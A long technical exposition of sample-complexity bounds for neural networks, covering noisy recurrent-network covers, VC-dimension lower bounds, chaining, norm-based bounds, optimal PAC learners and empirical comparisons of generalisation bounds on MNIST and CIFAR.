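In the example with 1/y, take σ = 0.01 and a total variation radius of 0.1. Slopes that differ by at most 0.002 give noisy outputs within 0.1 of each other, so 250 slopes form a cover. Applying 1/y or any other function to the noisy outputs preserves this cover.

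### One cover for all T steps

Applying this argument separately at each step would give a sample size proportional to T at best. The inputs to the second step depend on the function chosen for the first, so each step would need its own cover, and the T metric entropies would add. This treats the network as if it could use a different block at every step.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani avoid the extra overhead by requiring a global cover, which works for every random input. Let g be a noisy block and ĝ a member of the cover with d_TV(g(X), ĝ(X)) ≤ η for every random input X. The proof compares the recurrent networks built from g and ĝ by induction over time steps.

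1. After one step the distance is at most η, because both networks start from the zero state and receive the same input.

2. Suppose that the distance is at most tη after t steps. Dropping the extra output number cannot increase it, and appending the same new input vector to both states leaves it unchanged.

3. If ĝ acts on both states, the distance is still at most tη, by the data-processing inequality.

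4. Replacing ĝ by g in one of the two networks adds at most η, because the two blocks are close on every random input. The distance after t + 1 steps is therefore at most (t + 1)η.

After T steps the distance is at most Tη, so a cover of one step at radius ν/T gives a cover of the whole network at radius ν with no more members than the one-step cover.

Without noise, the same induction in ordinary distance gives a bound of Tη only if the block never enlarges the difference between two states. If it can enlarge a difference by a factor s > 1 at every step, the bound becomes η·(s^T − 1)/(s − 1). For s = 1.1 and T = 1,000, that is about 2.5 × 10⁴² · η. If the entropy is w·ln(1/η), the finer cover needed to offset this factor adds about 98 per weight to the entropy, and this addition grows in proportion to T. With noise, the finer cover adds only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 per weight.

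### A cover for one noisy layer

The induction needs a finite global cover of one step, and sigmoid functions x → s(ax) with unbounded slopes do not have one, as noted at the start. Adding noise to the input makes a finite cover possible. With σ = 0.01, the outputs of two sigmoids with slopes above 100,000 can differ by more than 0.00005 only if the noisy input falls within 0.0001 of zero, which has probability at most 0.8%. With noise on the output as well, the total variation distance between their output distributions is at most about 0.01. At that radius, one function covers all slopes above 100,000, and finitely many cover the rest.

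For a layer with d inputs and p units, noise on both sides and any weights, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani proved in 2022 that there is a global cover at radius η with metric entropy at most

p(d + 1) · ln( 30·d^(5/2)·Λ^(3/2) / (η^(3/2)·σ²) ), where Λ = ln(5d/(ησ)).

They approximate the distribution of the noisy input by mixtures of Gaussians and cover the layer's outputs on these mixtures. The resulting bound does not depend on the norms of the weights, and it depends on the noise level only logarithmically. For a block with several layers, the entropies of the layers add, and each layer receives a share of η. At radius ν, the recurrent network then has an entropy of order w·ln(wT/(νσ)), ignoring a logarithmic term inside the logarithm.

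The single-layer theorem extends to other activations that are bounded, monotone and Lipschitz. Whether a similar result holds for unbounded activations such as ReLU is open.

### Averaging out the noise

Agnostic PAC learning is defined for deterministic functions, so the learner's class consists of the networks' average outputs over the noise. In practice, one could estimate an average by running the network repeatedly. Outputs between −1/2 and 1/2 have standard deviation at most 1/2, so averaging 10,000 runs gives a standard error of at most 0.005.

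If two random variables take values in an interval of length 1, their means differ by at most their total variation distance ν. The probability mass they share contributes equally to both means, and moving the remaining mass ν across the interval changes the mean by at most ν. A total variation cover of the noisy networks is therefore also a cover of the averaged networks in the worst-point distance, and hence in the averaged distance.

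One detail of the proof needs repair. The cover is for outputs with noise added at the end, and these are unbounded. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that this final noise makes no difference because its average is zero. It does leave the means unchanged, but it can reduce the total variation distance, so outputs that are close with the noise may be less close without it. One can instead cut the noise off at ten standard deviations, which it exceeds with probability about 10^(−23). The outputs then lie in an interval of length 1 + 20σ, so for σ = 0.01 the means differ by at most 1.2ν plus a negligible amount. For large σ, a similar cut-off only adds another logarithm inside the logarithm.

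### The sample size

The ramp-loss theorem now applies, with an output radius of γα for a scale α proportional to ε. For a fixed margin γ and σ below 1, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani obtain a sufficient sample size of order

( w·ln(T/σ) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where the notation hides logarithms of w and 1/ε.

The logarithm of 1/ε is there because they replace Dudley's integral by a rectangle. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the full integral removes it. Write the entropy of the ramp losses as a constant times w·ln(A/ν), where A is a fixed power of wT/σ. The average of ln(1/ν) over radii from 0 to 1/2 is 1 + ln 2, and the square root is concave, so

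∫ √(ln(A/ν)) dν ≤ ½·√(1 + ln(2A)), with ν from 0 to 1/2.

The right-hand side does not depend on ε, so the sample size is of order (w·ln(wT/σ) + ln(1/δ))/ε². As for other parametric classes, however, chaining has large constants, so the one-radius argument gives a better bound at realistic sample sizes.

A single-layer block with 80 state numbers, 20 new inputs per step and 81 outputs has 8,100 weights. If γ = 0.5 and the one-radius argument brings twice the complexity of the ramp losses down to 0.05, the single-layer theorem gives these sample sizes for different values of T.

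| Noise level σ | T = 1 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 280 million | 350 million | 430 million |
| 10^(−17) | 760 million | 830 million | 900 million |

Making the sequence a million times longer raises the requirement by about half at the higher noise level and by less than a fifth at the lower one. Even for T = 1, the requirement is about 35,000 examples per weight.

### Without noise, the sample size grows with T

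The lower bound starts from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of two-valued functions can label in every possible way. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Koiran and Sontag prove the following bounds, which omit constants.

| Activation | VC dimension at least | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | w·log(T/w) | the smaller of wT·log(wT) and w² + w·log(wT) |
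| Fixed nonlinear polynomial | wT | wT |
| Fixed piecewise polynomial | wT | w²T |
| Standard sigmoid | wT | w⁴T² |

The lower bound wT comes from a network that stores β numbers between 0 and 1, each with about T binary digits, and reads out one digit per step. Each test sequence is zero except at one position j, where the entry is one of the values 1, …, β. On the sequence with value i at position j, the network returns digit j of number i. There are about βT such sequences, and a suitable choice of digits produces any labelling of them.

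For the readout, a storage unit x holds what is left of a number, and a threshold unit y holds its leading digit. The updates are

x ← 2x − y and y ← 1 if 4x − 2y > 1, otherwise 0,

with the old values of x and y on the right-hand sides. Each step doubles the number and removes the digit in front. Further threshold units check whether the current input equals i, and the output unit remembers whether it has seen a digit 1 at the right moment. The network has 14β + 2 weights, so its VC dimension is at least about wT/14. On a finite set of inputs, sigmoid units can imitate both the threshold units and the linear ones.

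Extending this to Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's class takes more care than their short proof suggests. Koiran and Sontag count only the connections a network uses, and they store the β numbers in the initial state. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani start the state at zero and count every entry of every weight matrix in w. A network with order β units then has order β² weights, so the construction above would give only √w·T.

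Storing the numbers in a full weight matrix restores the rate. Let n input channels feed n storage units through an n × n matrix whose entries each hold about T digits. The first input vector switches on one channel, which loads that channel's n entries into the storage units, and a later input determines which unit is read and when. The network has order n² weights and can produce every possible labeling of a set of about n²T sequences.

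Under the 0-1 loss, a class of VC dimension d needs order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, by a general theorem in Anthony and Bartlett's textbook. For the ramp loss, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use the rescaling lemma described earlier, by which the best ramp risk in the class equals the best error rate if γ is below 1/2. Rescaling the output weights is safe in a recurrent network because the block does not feed its output number back, so the states at all steps stay the same. A learner that comes within ε of the best ramp risk is therefore also within ε of the best error rate, and it needs at least as many examples as learning under the 0-1 loss does. For ε and δ below 1/40, this gives a lower bound of order

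( wT + ln(1/δ) ) / ε².

Rescaling does not change an output of exactly 0. These networks have no bias terms, so they always output 0 on the all-zero sequence. That counts as a positive prediction, but its ramp loss is 1, so the lemma as stated fails on that sequence. The lower bound still holds because its proof uses the lemma only on the sequences in the construction, where the outputs can all be nonzero.

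Up to logarithms, the two bounds depend on w, ε and δ in the same way, but the bound without noise has T where the bound with noise has ln(T/σ).

### Does finite precision explain the logarithm?

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that the logarithmic rate is more realistic in practice. They reason that if σ is smaller than the computer's precision, the noisy and noiseless networks are effectively the same when run, and that such a small σ increases the bound only logarithmically.

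The finite-class bound gives a stronger conclusion. With b bits per weight, the class has at most 2^(bw) functions for any sequence length, so the bound does not depend on T. In the example with 8,100 weights, Massart's lemma gives 140 million examples at 32 bits and 290 million at 64 bits, both below the numbers in the table for the noisy network with a thousand steps. At σ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the total variation cover is as large as the class of networks with 76 bits per weight.

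This does not contradict the lower bound, because the construction needs numbers with about T digits. A 64-bit number runs out of digits after at most 64 doublings, and a class of 2^(bw) functions cannot have a VC dimension above bw. The VC dimension can therefore grow in proportion to T only until T is of order b.

Koiran and Sontag prove a related result for networks with finite state and exact weights. A network of n threshold units has only 2^n states. If its inputs come from a fixed finite set, a finite table describes its one-step behavior, and two networks with the same table and the same initial state agree on sequences of every length. The VC dimension is then at most of order wn + w·log w, regardless of the sequence length T. As in the proof with noise, the bound is smaller because the one-step function is chosen only once.

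A noise level below machine precision is also a weaker reason to apply the theorem than it looks. Rounding removes such noise from the program, but the theorem is about exact arithmetic, where the noise carries over from step to step. In a network that doubles its state at each step, noise of size 10^(−17) reaches order 1 after 57 steps, so the averaged noisy network can differ greatly from the noiseless one. The lower bound comes from networks of this kind. The finite-class bound covers the program as it runs, including rounding errors.

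The bound from counting weight settings also covers noisy networks with b-bit weights, because the weights determine the average output. The noise theorem is therefore needed only when the weights are real numbers, or have so many bits that counting gives a worse bound than the cover. The theorem shows that, for exact weights of any size, limiting the precision of the signals between units is enough to reduce the dependence on T from linear to logarithmic.

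## Lower bounds: how much each step can lose

A sample size of thousands of examples per weight could reflect a hard learning problem or a loose proof. Lower bounds help distinguish the two because they limit how much any improvement to a given step could reduce the sample size.

### The size of the cover

Covering a network by rounding its weights could be wasteful, since many different weight settings compute nearly the same function. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, prove that for ReLU networks the waste is at most a constant factor. They consider networks of width at most W and depth at most L, with weights between −B and B for some B ≥ 1, and measure distance over the unit cube of inputs. For W and L of at least 60 and any radius ν below 1/2, the metric entropy lies between c·K and C·K, where

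K = W²L · ( L·ln((W + 1)B) + ln(1/ν) ).

The proof gives C = 30 and c = 1/92,160,000, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 2.8 billion. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof simple and say that better ones are possible. The theorem establishes how the entropy grows with width, depth and radius, but not whether a particular cover is ten or a thousand times too large.

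The lower bound comes from constructing many networks that are far apart. Half of the layers can reproduce any piecewise linear function on [0, 1] with about W²L/24,000 equally spaced breakpoints, if its values are small enough. The other half multiply the result by a factor that grows exponentially with L. Each breakpoint then has exponentially many distinguishable heights, which gives the L inside the bracket.

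The same lower bound holds for the uniform covering number N_U, which is defined by covers on samples, once m is large, because the averaged distances between finitely many functions on a large random sample from the cube are close to their distances over the whole cube. The theorem shows that any cover of the network outputs must be large, but the ramp losses could still have a smaller cover. The networks in the construction have very large outputs, and the ramp loss is unaffected by differences outside the interval from −γ to γ.

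Ou and Bölcskei show that if each weight is stored in b bits, b must be at least of order L·ln((W + 1)B) + ln(1/κ) to approximate every network in the class to within κ. The number of bits per weight therefore has to grow with the depth.

In regression, suppose a learner sees m noisy values of an unknown function on [0, 1] that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Earlier work with deep ReLU networks bounded the squared error by (ln m)⁶·m^(−2/3), up to constants. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 700 at a million examples, far above 4, the largest possible squared distance between two functions with values between −1 and 1. Ou and Bölcskei remove the factor (ln m)⁶ by using networks of fixed width with weights between −1 and 1, and by replacing the VC dimension with covering numbers. Their networks of depth L approximate the unknown function to within order L^(−2) and have metric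 entropy of order L². The squared error is then at most of order L^(−4) + L²/m, and choosing L = m^(1/6) gives m^(−2/3). A 1999 theorem of Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron, which derives the best rate from the metric entropy of the class of unknown functions, shows that no estimator has a faster rate.

### Symmetrisation

Symmetrisation bounds the expected gap between risk and empirical risk by twice the Rademacher complexity. The reverse inequality also holds, with a different constant. For losses shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2,

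E sup |E g − Ê_S g| ≥ ½·Rad_m(G) − 1/(4√m).

The proof reverses the earlier argument. Subtracting E g from each loss g changes the complexity by at most 1/(2√m). Comparing the centred losses with a ghost sample, then dropping the signs, which do not affect the distribution of the differences, shows that the centred complexity is at most twice the expected largest gap. If the complexity is 0.05 at 10,000 examples, the largest gap in the class is therefore at least 0.0225 on average. For classes whose complexity is well above 1/√m, symmetrisation overestimates the expected largest gap by at most a factor of about four.

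### The logarithm in Dudley's integral

Linear functions x → w·x, with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most b, show how much chaining can lose. The best w for a given draw of signs points along Σ σᵢxᵢ, so

Rad_S = (B/m) · E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (B/m) · √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ) ≤ Bb/√m.

The first inequality holds because a mean is at most the root mean square, and the cross terms average to zero. By Khintchine's inequality, this step loses at most a factor of √2. With B = 1, inputs of length 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is between 0.007 and 0.01. Dudley's bound with entropy 1/ν² and the best cutoff gives 0.54, at least 54 times too large. The constant in front of the integral contributes a factor of 12, and the logarithm a factor of 4.5.

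Part of the logarithm comes from using uniform covers. The bound 1/ν² holds for the worst sample at each radius, but no single sample is the worst at every radius. On m orthogonal inputs, for example, all the entropy lies at radii below 1/√m and the integral has no logarithm. The rest of the logarithm comes from chaining itself. If every input is a coordinate vector and the j-th one appears with frequency proportional to 1/j, the complexity is still at most 1/√m, but Dudley's integral for this sample is larger by a factor of order √(ln m).

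For other classes, a theorem of Vladimir Sudakov tells us when the integral is tight. (Dudley later wrote that Sudakov had also been the first to state and prove the upper bound that carries Dudley's name.) Let Gau_S(G) be the complexity with independent standard normal variables in place of the signs. Then, for every radius ν,

Gau_S(G) ≥ 0.48 · ν · √( ln N(ν) / m ).

To prove this, we pick N(ν) functions that are pairwise more than ν apart. The difference between any two of their random sums has standard deviation at least ν/√m. For independent normal variables with standard deviation ν/√(2m), the difference between any two has standard deviation exactly ν/√m. By a comparison theorem, the expected maximum of the random sums is therefore at least that of the independent variables.

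Replacing normal variables with random signs loses a factor of at most √(2·ln(2m)) for m examples, or about 4.5 when m = 10,000. This follows from the contraction lemma, because a normal variable is a random sign times its absolute value, and the expected maximum of m such absolute values is at most √(2·ln(2m)).

Sudakov's bound has the same form as the contribution of a single link of the chain, so each link contributes at most 12.5 times the Gaussian complexity. A chain needs only about ½·log₂ m links. So for any class, the chaining bound exceeds the Gaussian complexity by at most a factor of order ln m, and the Rademacher complexity by at most a factor of order (ln m)^(3/2). Srebro and colleagues also get the power 3/2 when they go from a class's Rademacher complexity to its covering numbers and back through Dudley's integral. Their logarithmic factor is 49 at 10,000 examples.

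When the entropy grows like ν^(−p) with p ≠ 2, the terms at one end of the chain dominate the sum, and the upper and lower bounds on the Gaussian complexity agree up to constants. At p = 2, the exponent in most norm-based bounds for networks, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ln m.

Michel Talagrand's generic chaining removes this gap. Choose finite sets T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where T₀ has one member and T_n has at most 2^(2^n). Up to constants and the factor 1/√m, the two bounds are

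- Dudley: Σ 2^(n/2) · sup d₂(g, T_n), with a separate supremum over g for each n,
- generic chaining: sup Σ 2^(n/2) · d₂(g, T_n), with one supremum over g for the whole sum.

Dudley's bound adds the worst distance at each scale, even when different functions are worst at different scales. In the example with coordinate vectors, a weight vector of length 1 that puts most of its length on the frequent coordinates has little left for the rare ones, so no function is worst at every scale. Talagrand proved in 1987 that the best choice of sets T_n gives the Gaussian complexity of every class up to a constant. Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała settled the corresponding question for random signs in 2014. Finding good sets T_n is usually harder than bounding covering numbers, so bounds for networks generally use Dudley's integral and accept the logarithm.

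### Products of norms

The bound by Bartlett and colleagues contains the product P of the layers' spectral norms and a correction T^(3/2) for the lengths of the rows. They prove that the product is necessary. For ReLU networks with at least two units in each hidden layer, the complexity of the outputs is at least c·βP/√m, where β is the root mean square length of the inputs. (The printed inequality lacks the 1/m that is in their definition of complexity.)

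Two ReLU units can together represent a number z of either sign, where one outputs max(0, z) and the other outputs max(0, −z). The network can therefore compute any linear function with a weight vector of length P/2, and c = 0.35 follows from Khintchine's inequality.

This lower bound has no factor corresponding to T. For the ten rank-10 matrices compared earlier, the upper and lower bounds on the sample size therefore differ by a factor of T³ = 10⁷, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

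According to Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, a bound based on the product of the spectral norms needs some correction. If the spectral norms are the only constraint, the complexity of networks of width h can be as large as √h times that product. At width 1,000 this factor is about 32, which means 1,000 times as many examples because the sample size grows with the square of the complexity. For networks with more than one layer, their construction uses an activation that mixes the coordinates, so it leaves open whether ordinary ReLU networks can also reach this complexity.

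With Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms, the lower bound has no factor of width. It nearly matches their upper bound for ReLU networks with L layers,

Rad_S(F) ≤ b · (√(2L·ln 2) + 1) · Π‖Wᵢ‖_F / √m.

Older proofs had 2^L in place of the bracket, because removing each activation by contraction doubled the bound. Golowich and colleagues apply the contraction inside an exponential function and take the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into L·ln 2. Optimising a free parameter then gives a factor that grows as √L. For ten layers, the factor falls from 1,024 to 4.7.

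The remaining √L factor is sometimes an artifact of the proof. For example, a single ReLU unit max(0, w·x) can be written as a network of any depth by adding layers that each multiply by a single number, and its complexity doesn't depend on the number of these layers. Golowich and colleagues prove a depth-free bound for networks whose product of Frobenius norms is at most M and whose product of spectral norms is at least Γ. Under these conditions, at least one of the first r layers must have a Frobenius norm close to its spectral norm, so its matrix is nearly rank 1. Replacing that matrix with a rank-1 matrix changes the output little. The layers after it then compute a Lipschitz function of one variable, and the class of such functions has a small covering number.

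The depth-free bound shrinks more slowly with the number of examples m, as m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2). With M/Γ = 10 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants, it is smaller than the depth-dependent bound only for networks with more than about 6,400 layers.

### The fat-shattering dimension

The pseudo-dimension of a real-valued class can be infinite because of differences too small to matter. The fat-shattering dimension ignores such differences. A class shatters inputs x₁, …, x_k at scale ν if there are thresholds s₁, …, s_k such that, for each of the 2^k patterns of plus and minus, some function in the class is at least sᵢ + ν at the inputs marked plus and at most sᵢ − ν at those marked minus. The dimension fat(ν) is the largest such k. Srebro and colleagues require a total gap of ν instead of 2ν, and Magen and Shamir use the same threshold for all the inputs.

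For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most b, fat(ν) is about B²b²/ν² if the inputs have enough dimensions. Producing any given pattern of outputs ±ν on k orthogonal inputs of length b takes a weight vector of length ν√k/b, which is at most B as long as k ≤ B²b²/ν². For functions on [0, 1] with total variation at most V, fat(ν) is about V/(2ν).

The fat-shattering dimension determines the metric entropy up to a logarithm and a change of scale. The 2^k functions that shatter k inputs are at least 2ν apart in the worst-point distance, so a cover at any radius below ν needs at least 2^k members. Srebro and colleagues bound the worst-point entropy from above by fat(ν/2)·ln(2eBm/(ν·fat(ν/2))) for functions with values between −B and B. For linear functions with B = b = 1, ν = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the entropy is 69 and the upper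 bound is about 2,900.

Magen and Shamir's exponential lower bound for a layer followed by an arbitrary Lipschitz function also uses this dimension. They choose inputs and weight matrices at random so that all the products Wx are far apart. A single Lipschitz function can then assign any outputs to those points, so varying W produces every pattern of outputs on the inputs.

### The least number of examples any learner needs

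A lower bound on complexity shows that uniform convergence is slow, but a learner might succeed without uniform convergence. The lower bound for learning uses the VC dimension d and applies to every algorithm.

Suppose d inputs are equally likely and the class can label them in every possible way. At each input, the label agrees with a hidden sign with probability (1 + a)/2. The best function in the class predicts the hidden sign at every input, and predicting the wrong sign at one input raises the error rate there by a. With m examples, the learner sees about m/d labels per input. If a = 0.2, labels agree with the hidden sign 60% of the time, and the majority of 41 labels is wrong for about one input in ten.

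In general, the majority is wrong with a probability of about Φ(−a·√(m/d)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Choosing the worst a gives an expected excess error of at least about 0.17·√(d/m). Aryeh Kontorovich and Iosif Pinelis proved in 2019 that this constant is exact for the expected excess error as m/d grows. An extra term of order ln(1/δ)/ε² in the sample size comes from a single input at which the learner must identify the hidden sign with probability at least 1 − δ. Altogether, every learner needs a sample size of order

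( d + ln(1/δ) ) / ε².

The same bound holds for the ramp loss, with k in place of d, if the class shatters k inputs at scale γ with all thresholds at 0. For each sign pattern, some function then has margins of at least γ and attains the lowest possible ramp risk, which equals the lowest error rate. A prediction with the wrong sign still adds at least a to the expected loss.

For linear functions with bounded weights, the proof gives a sample size with the right dependence on B, b, γ and ε. The contraction bound on the complexity gives a sample size of about 4B²b²/(γ²ε²), not counting the confidence term, and every learner needs about 0.029·B²b²/(γ²ε²) examples. The two differ by a factor of about 140.

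Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with L layers and w unbounded weights can have a VC dimension of order wL·ln(w/L). The factor L in the sample size for parameter counting is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. At ε = 0.05, the lower bound is about 12 examples per unit of dimension, while the one-radius argument required about 15,000. Improving the constants could therefore reduce the sample size by a factor of at most about 1,300.

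### When fewer examples are enough

The labels in the hard distribution above are almost coin flips. If the labels are more predictable, the sample size can fall from order 1/ε² towards 1/ε, because a loss between 0 and 1 with mean r has variance at most r. Its average over m examples therefore fluctuates by about √(r/m) instead of 1/√m.

Local complexities measure only the part of the class with risk at most r. If that part has complexity ψ(r), the error is on the order of r*, where ψ(r*) = r*. For classes of VC dimension d, ψ(r) is √(rd/m) up to logarithmic factors, so r* is about d/m.

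Let τ be the lowest error rate in the class. Up to logarithms, the excess error of ERM is of order

d/m + √(τd/m).

With d = 1,000 and a million examples, the bound is 0.017 for τ = 0.25, 0.004 for τ = 0.01 and 0.001 for τ = 0. Srebro and colleagues call such bounds optimistic rates. The saving in sample size lasts only while ε is not much smaller than τ.

Low label noise reduces the sample size needed, even when τ is large. Suppose that the class contains the best possible classifier and that the more likely label has probability at least (1 + h)/2 at every input. This rules out the nearly 50/50 labels used in the lower bound, and Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec showed in 2006 that the sample size falls to order d/(hε), up to logarithms. With d = 1,000, h = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that is 500,000 examples instead of 10 million.

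For classes with bounded norms and losses with corners, the 1/√m limit mentioned earlier comes from an example by Srebro and colleagues that uses the absolute loss |f(x) − y| and a class containing a perfect predictor. The inputs are 2m coordinate vectors, each with a target of ±1/√(2m). (The paper prints the targets as ±1/√m, which would need a weight vector of length √2 instead of 1.) After m examples the learner has seen at most half of the signs, so its expected loss is at least 0.35/√m. The example does not directly establish the same limit for the ramp loss, which is 0 for every margin above γ, whereas the absolute loss is positive on either side of the target.

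### Whether ERM is an optimal learner

In the worst case over all distributions, ERM is optimal up to constants under the 0-1 loss. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) notes that this holds even against improper learners, which may return a function outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that the original analysis of ERM had an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which Talagrand's 1994 chaining bounds removed.

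ERM is not optimal when some function in the class makes no errors. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) compares ERM's bound, (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, with the optimal (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. ERM needs the extra ln(1/ε) factor for some classes. Let the inputs be 1,000 equally likely points, let the correct label always be positive, and let the class contain every function that is negative on at most ten points. An ERM may label any ten unseen points negative, so its error rate can stay at 1% until fewer than ten points remain unseen. That takes about 4,600 examples, whereas d/ε is 1,000, with d = 10 and ε = 1%.

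Steve Hanneke found the first optimal learner for this case in 2016, and Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging is also optimal. Bagging trains ERM on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote.

Between these two cases, the comparison depends on τ. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) prove that ERM and every other learner restricted to functions in the class can have √(ln(1/τ)) times the optimal excess error. At τ = 0.01 the factor is 2.1, which corresponds to 4.6 times as many examples. They also construct a learner that is optimal for nearly all values of τ. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner that matches the known lower bounds at every τ, up to constants. These gains are small compared with the factor of 1,300 that the constants in the parameter-counting bounds leave open.

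In all these lower bounds, the distribution depends on the sample size m. In the coin-flip example, the labels get closer to fair coin flips as m grows. For one fixed distribution, the error can fall much faster. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* cites experiments from the early 1990s that showed this, and later proofs of exponentially fast rates for kernel methods and stochastic gradient descent under specific assumptions.

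## Measurements on trained networks, and the case against uniform convergence

The lower bounds above concern the worst-case distribution. In practice, people train networks on particular data with a particular algorithm, and the covering bounds for these networks are enormous. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that better constants would not solve the problem, because a trained classifier can generalise well where uniform convergence fails.

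### The sample size at which a bound becomes informative

An upper bound on an error rate is informative only if it is below 1. In 2022 Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani used this to define NVAC, a measure for comparing bounds. For a network trained on m examples, the NVAC is mn, where n is the smallest number of copies of the training sample for which the training ramp loss plus the bound, computed for mn examples, is at most 1. Copying the sample raises the sample size in the formula but leaves the training loss and the weights unchanged.

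In their version of the bound, a rectangle replaces Dudley's integral. For M examples, and without the small confidence term, the bound on the error rate is

R̂ + 8α + (12/√M) · √( ln N_U(α, F_γ, M) ).

They set α = (1 − R̂)/10 and solve for the M that makes the last term equal 2α, so that the total is R̂ + 10α = 1. This gives M = 36·ln N_U/α². For a network with training ramp loss near 0, the NVAC is therefore about 3,600 times the metric entropy at radius 0.1.

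They trained fully connected sigmoid networks on 59,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and evaluated them with γ = 0.1. The baseline network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 250 units and ten outputs, for a total of 323,500 weights. Other networks had two to five hidden layers, or widths from 64 to 1,500. Of the five covers they compared, the one for noisy networks gave the smallest NVAC throughout. They plot the values without listing them, so the baseline values below are calculated from their formulas. Two of the rows depend on the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, taken here as 220, the value implied by their numbers for the widest network.

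| Cover | Metric entropy at radius 0.1 | NVAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, noise σ = 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Weights, using Lipschitz constants | 2 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Pseudo-dimension | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²² |
| Sums of absolute weights only | 10⁷⁷ | 3 × 10⁸⁰ |

The fifth cover, the spectral-norm cover by Bartlett and colleagues, depends on the norms of the trained matrices. For the widest network, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani report a factor of about 10⁹ from the norms and 4 × 10⁴ from the radius and the margin. The NVAC is then above 10¹⁷, even without the input lengths and the logarithm. The noise cover gives an NVAC of about 10¹² for the same network. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani remark that norm-based bounds ought to do well on networks with so many parameters. They put the parameter count at 5 × 10⁹, but the layers they describe have about 5.7 million weights.

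They also report that the noise cover still gives the best bound when the noise has a standard deviation of only 10^(−240). For the baseline network, the printed formulas give a crossover nearer 10^(−190). As with the recurrent networks, counting weight settings gives a better bound than the noise cover. With 32 bits per weight, the finite-class bound for the baseline network falls below 1 at 3.6 million examples, about 60 times the size of the training set.

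With the noise cover from the table's top row, the one-radius argument gives a bound below 1 once there are about 32 million examples, instead of 40 billion.

A large NVAC does not make a bound false. For the baseline network and its 59,000 training images, the noise cover bounds the error rate by about 150, which is correct but uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reaching the NVAC is not enough to make a bound useful, since guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1 instead of 1 takes at least 100 times as many examples.

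### Margins of trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues used their theorem to compare data sets instead of computing a numerical bound. They divided each training example's margin by β·P·T^(3/2)/√m, the part of the bound that depends on the norms and the inputs, and plotted the distribution of these normalised margins. A network with larger normalised margins has a smaller bound.

They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, by plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the raw margins looked similar whether the labels were true or random. After normalisation, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as they should be for a network that has only memorised its training data. MNIST had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10 with true labels, but slightly smaller ones with random labels. During training,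 the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, while the normalised margins stabilised.

These experiments show that the bound varies with how hard the labels are to fit. But the normalised margins for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can learn something about CIFAR-100 and nothing about random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins.

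In their 2025 paper on rank-sparse networks, Ledent and colleagues tested how bounds change with width. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, held all spectral norms at 1, and varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000. Parameter counting gives a bound that grows in proportion to the width. Their bound did the same up to a width of 300, but it then stayed roughly constant up to 700, as did the test error, and rose again from 800. On MNIST, with weight decay and extra linear layers to encourage low rank, their bound also grew more slowly with width than the others.

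The plotted values leave out constants and logarithms, an omission the paper calls standard practice. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 60,000 examples, the theorem's constants and the logarithm of the sample size would multiply them by about 10,000. The experiments are therefore evidence about how the bound grows with width, but the plotted values do not guarantee any error rate.

### Ranking networks by their bounds

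A bound that is far too large could still help choose between networks if it were larger for those that generalise worse. In 2019 Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and three co-authors tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 complexity measures for them, some taken from bounds. The networks varied in batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, with three values for each. They trained every network to the same low cross-entropy, so differences in training loss could not explain differences in test error.

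They scored each measure by its Kendall rank correlation with the gap between test and training error. This is the number of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 0.5 means that the orders agree for 75% of pairs. A measure can score high because one setting, such as depth, affects both it and the gap, so they also computed the correlation among networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over the settings.

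Measures based on the product of spectral norms, like the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, were clearly negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, so they tended to be larger for networks that generalised better. Many other norm-based measures also did badly, particularly when the optimiser added randomness. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best, including some derived from PAC-Bayesian bounds.

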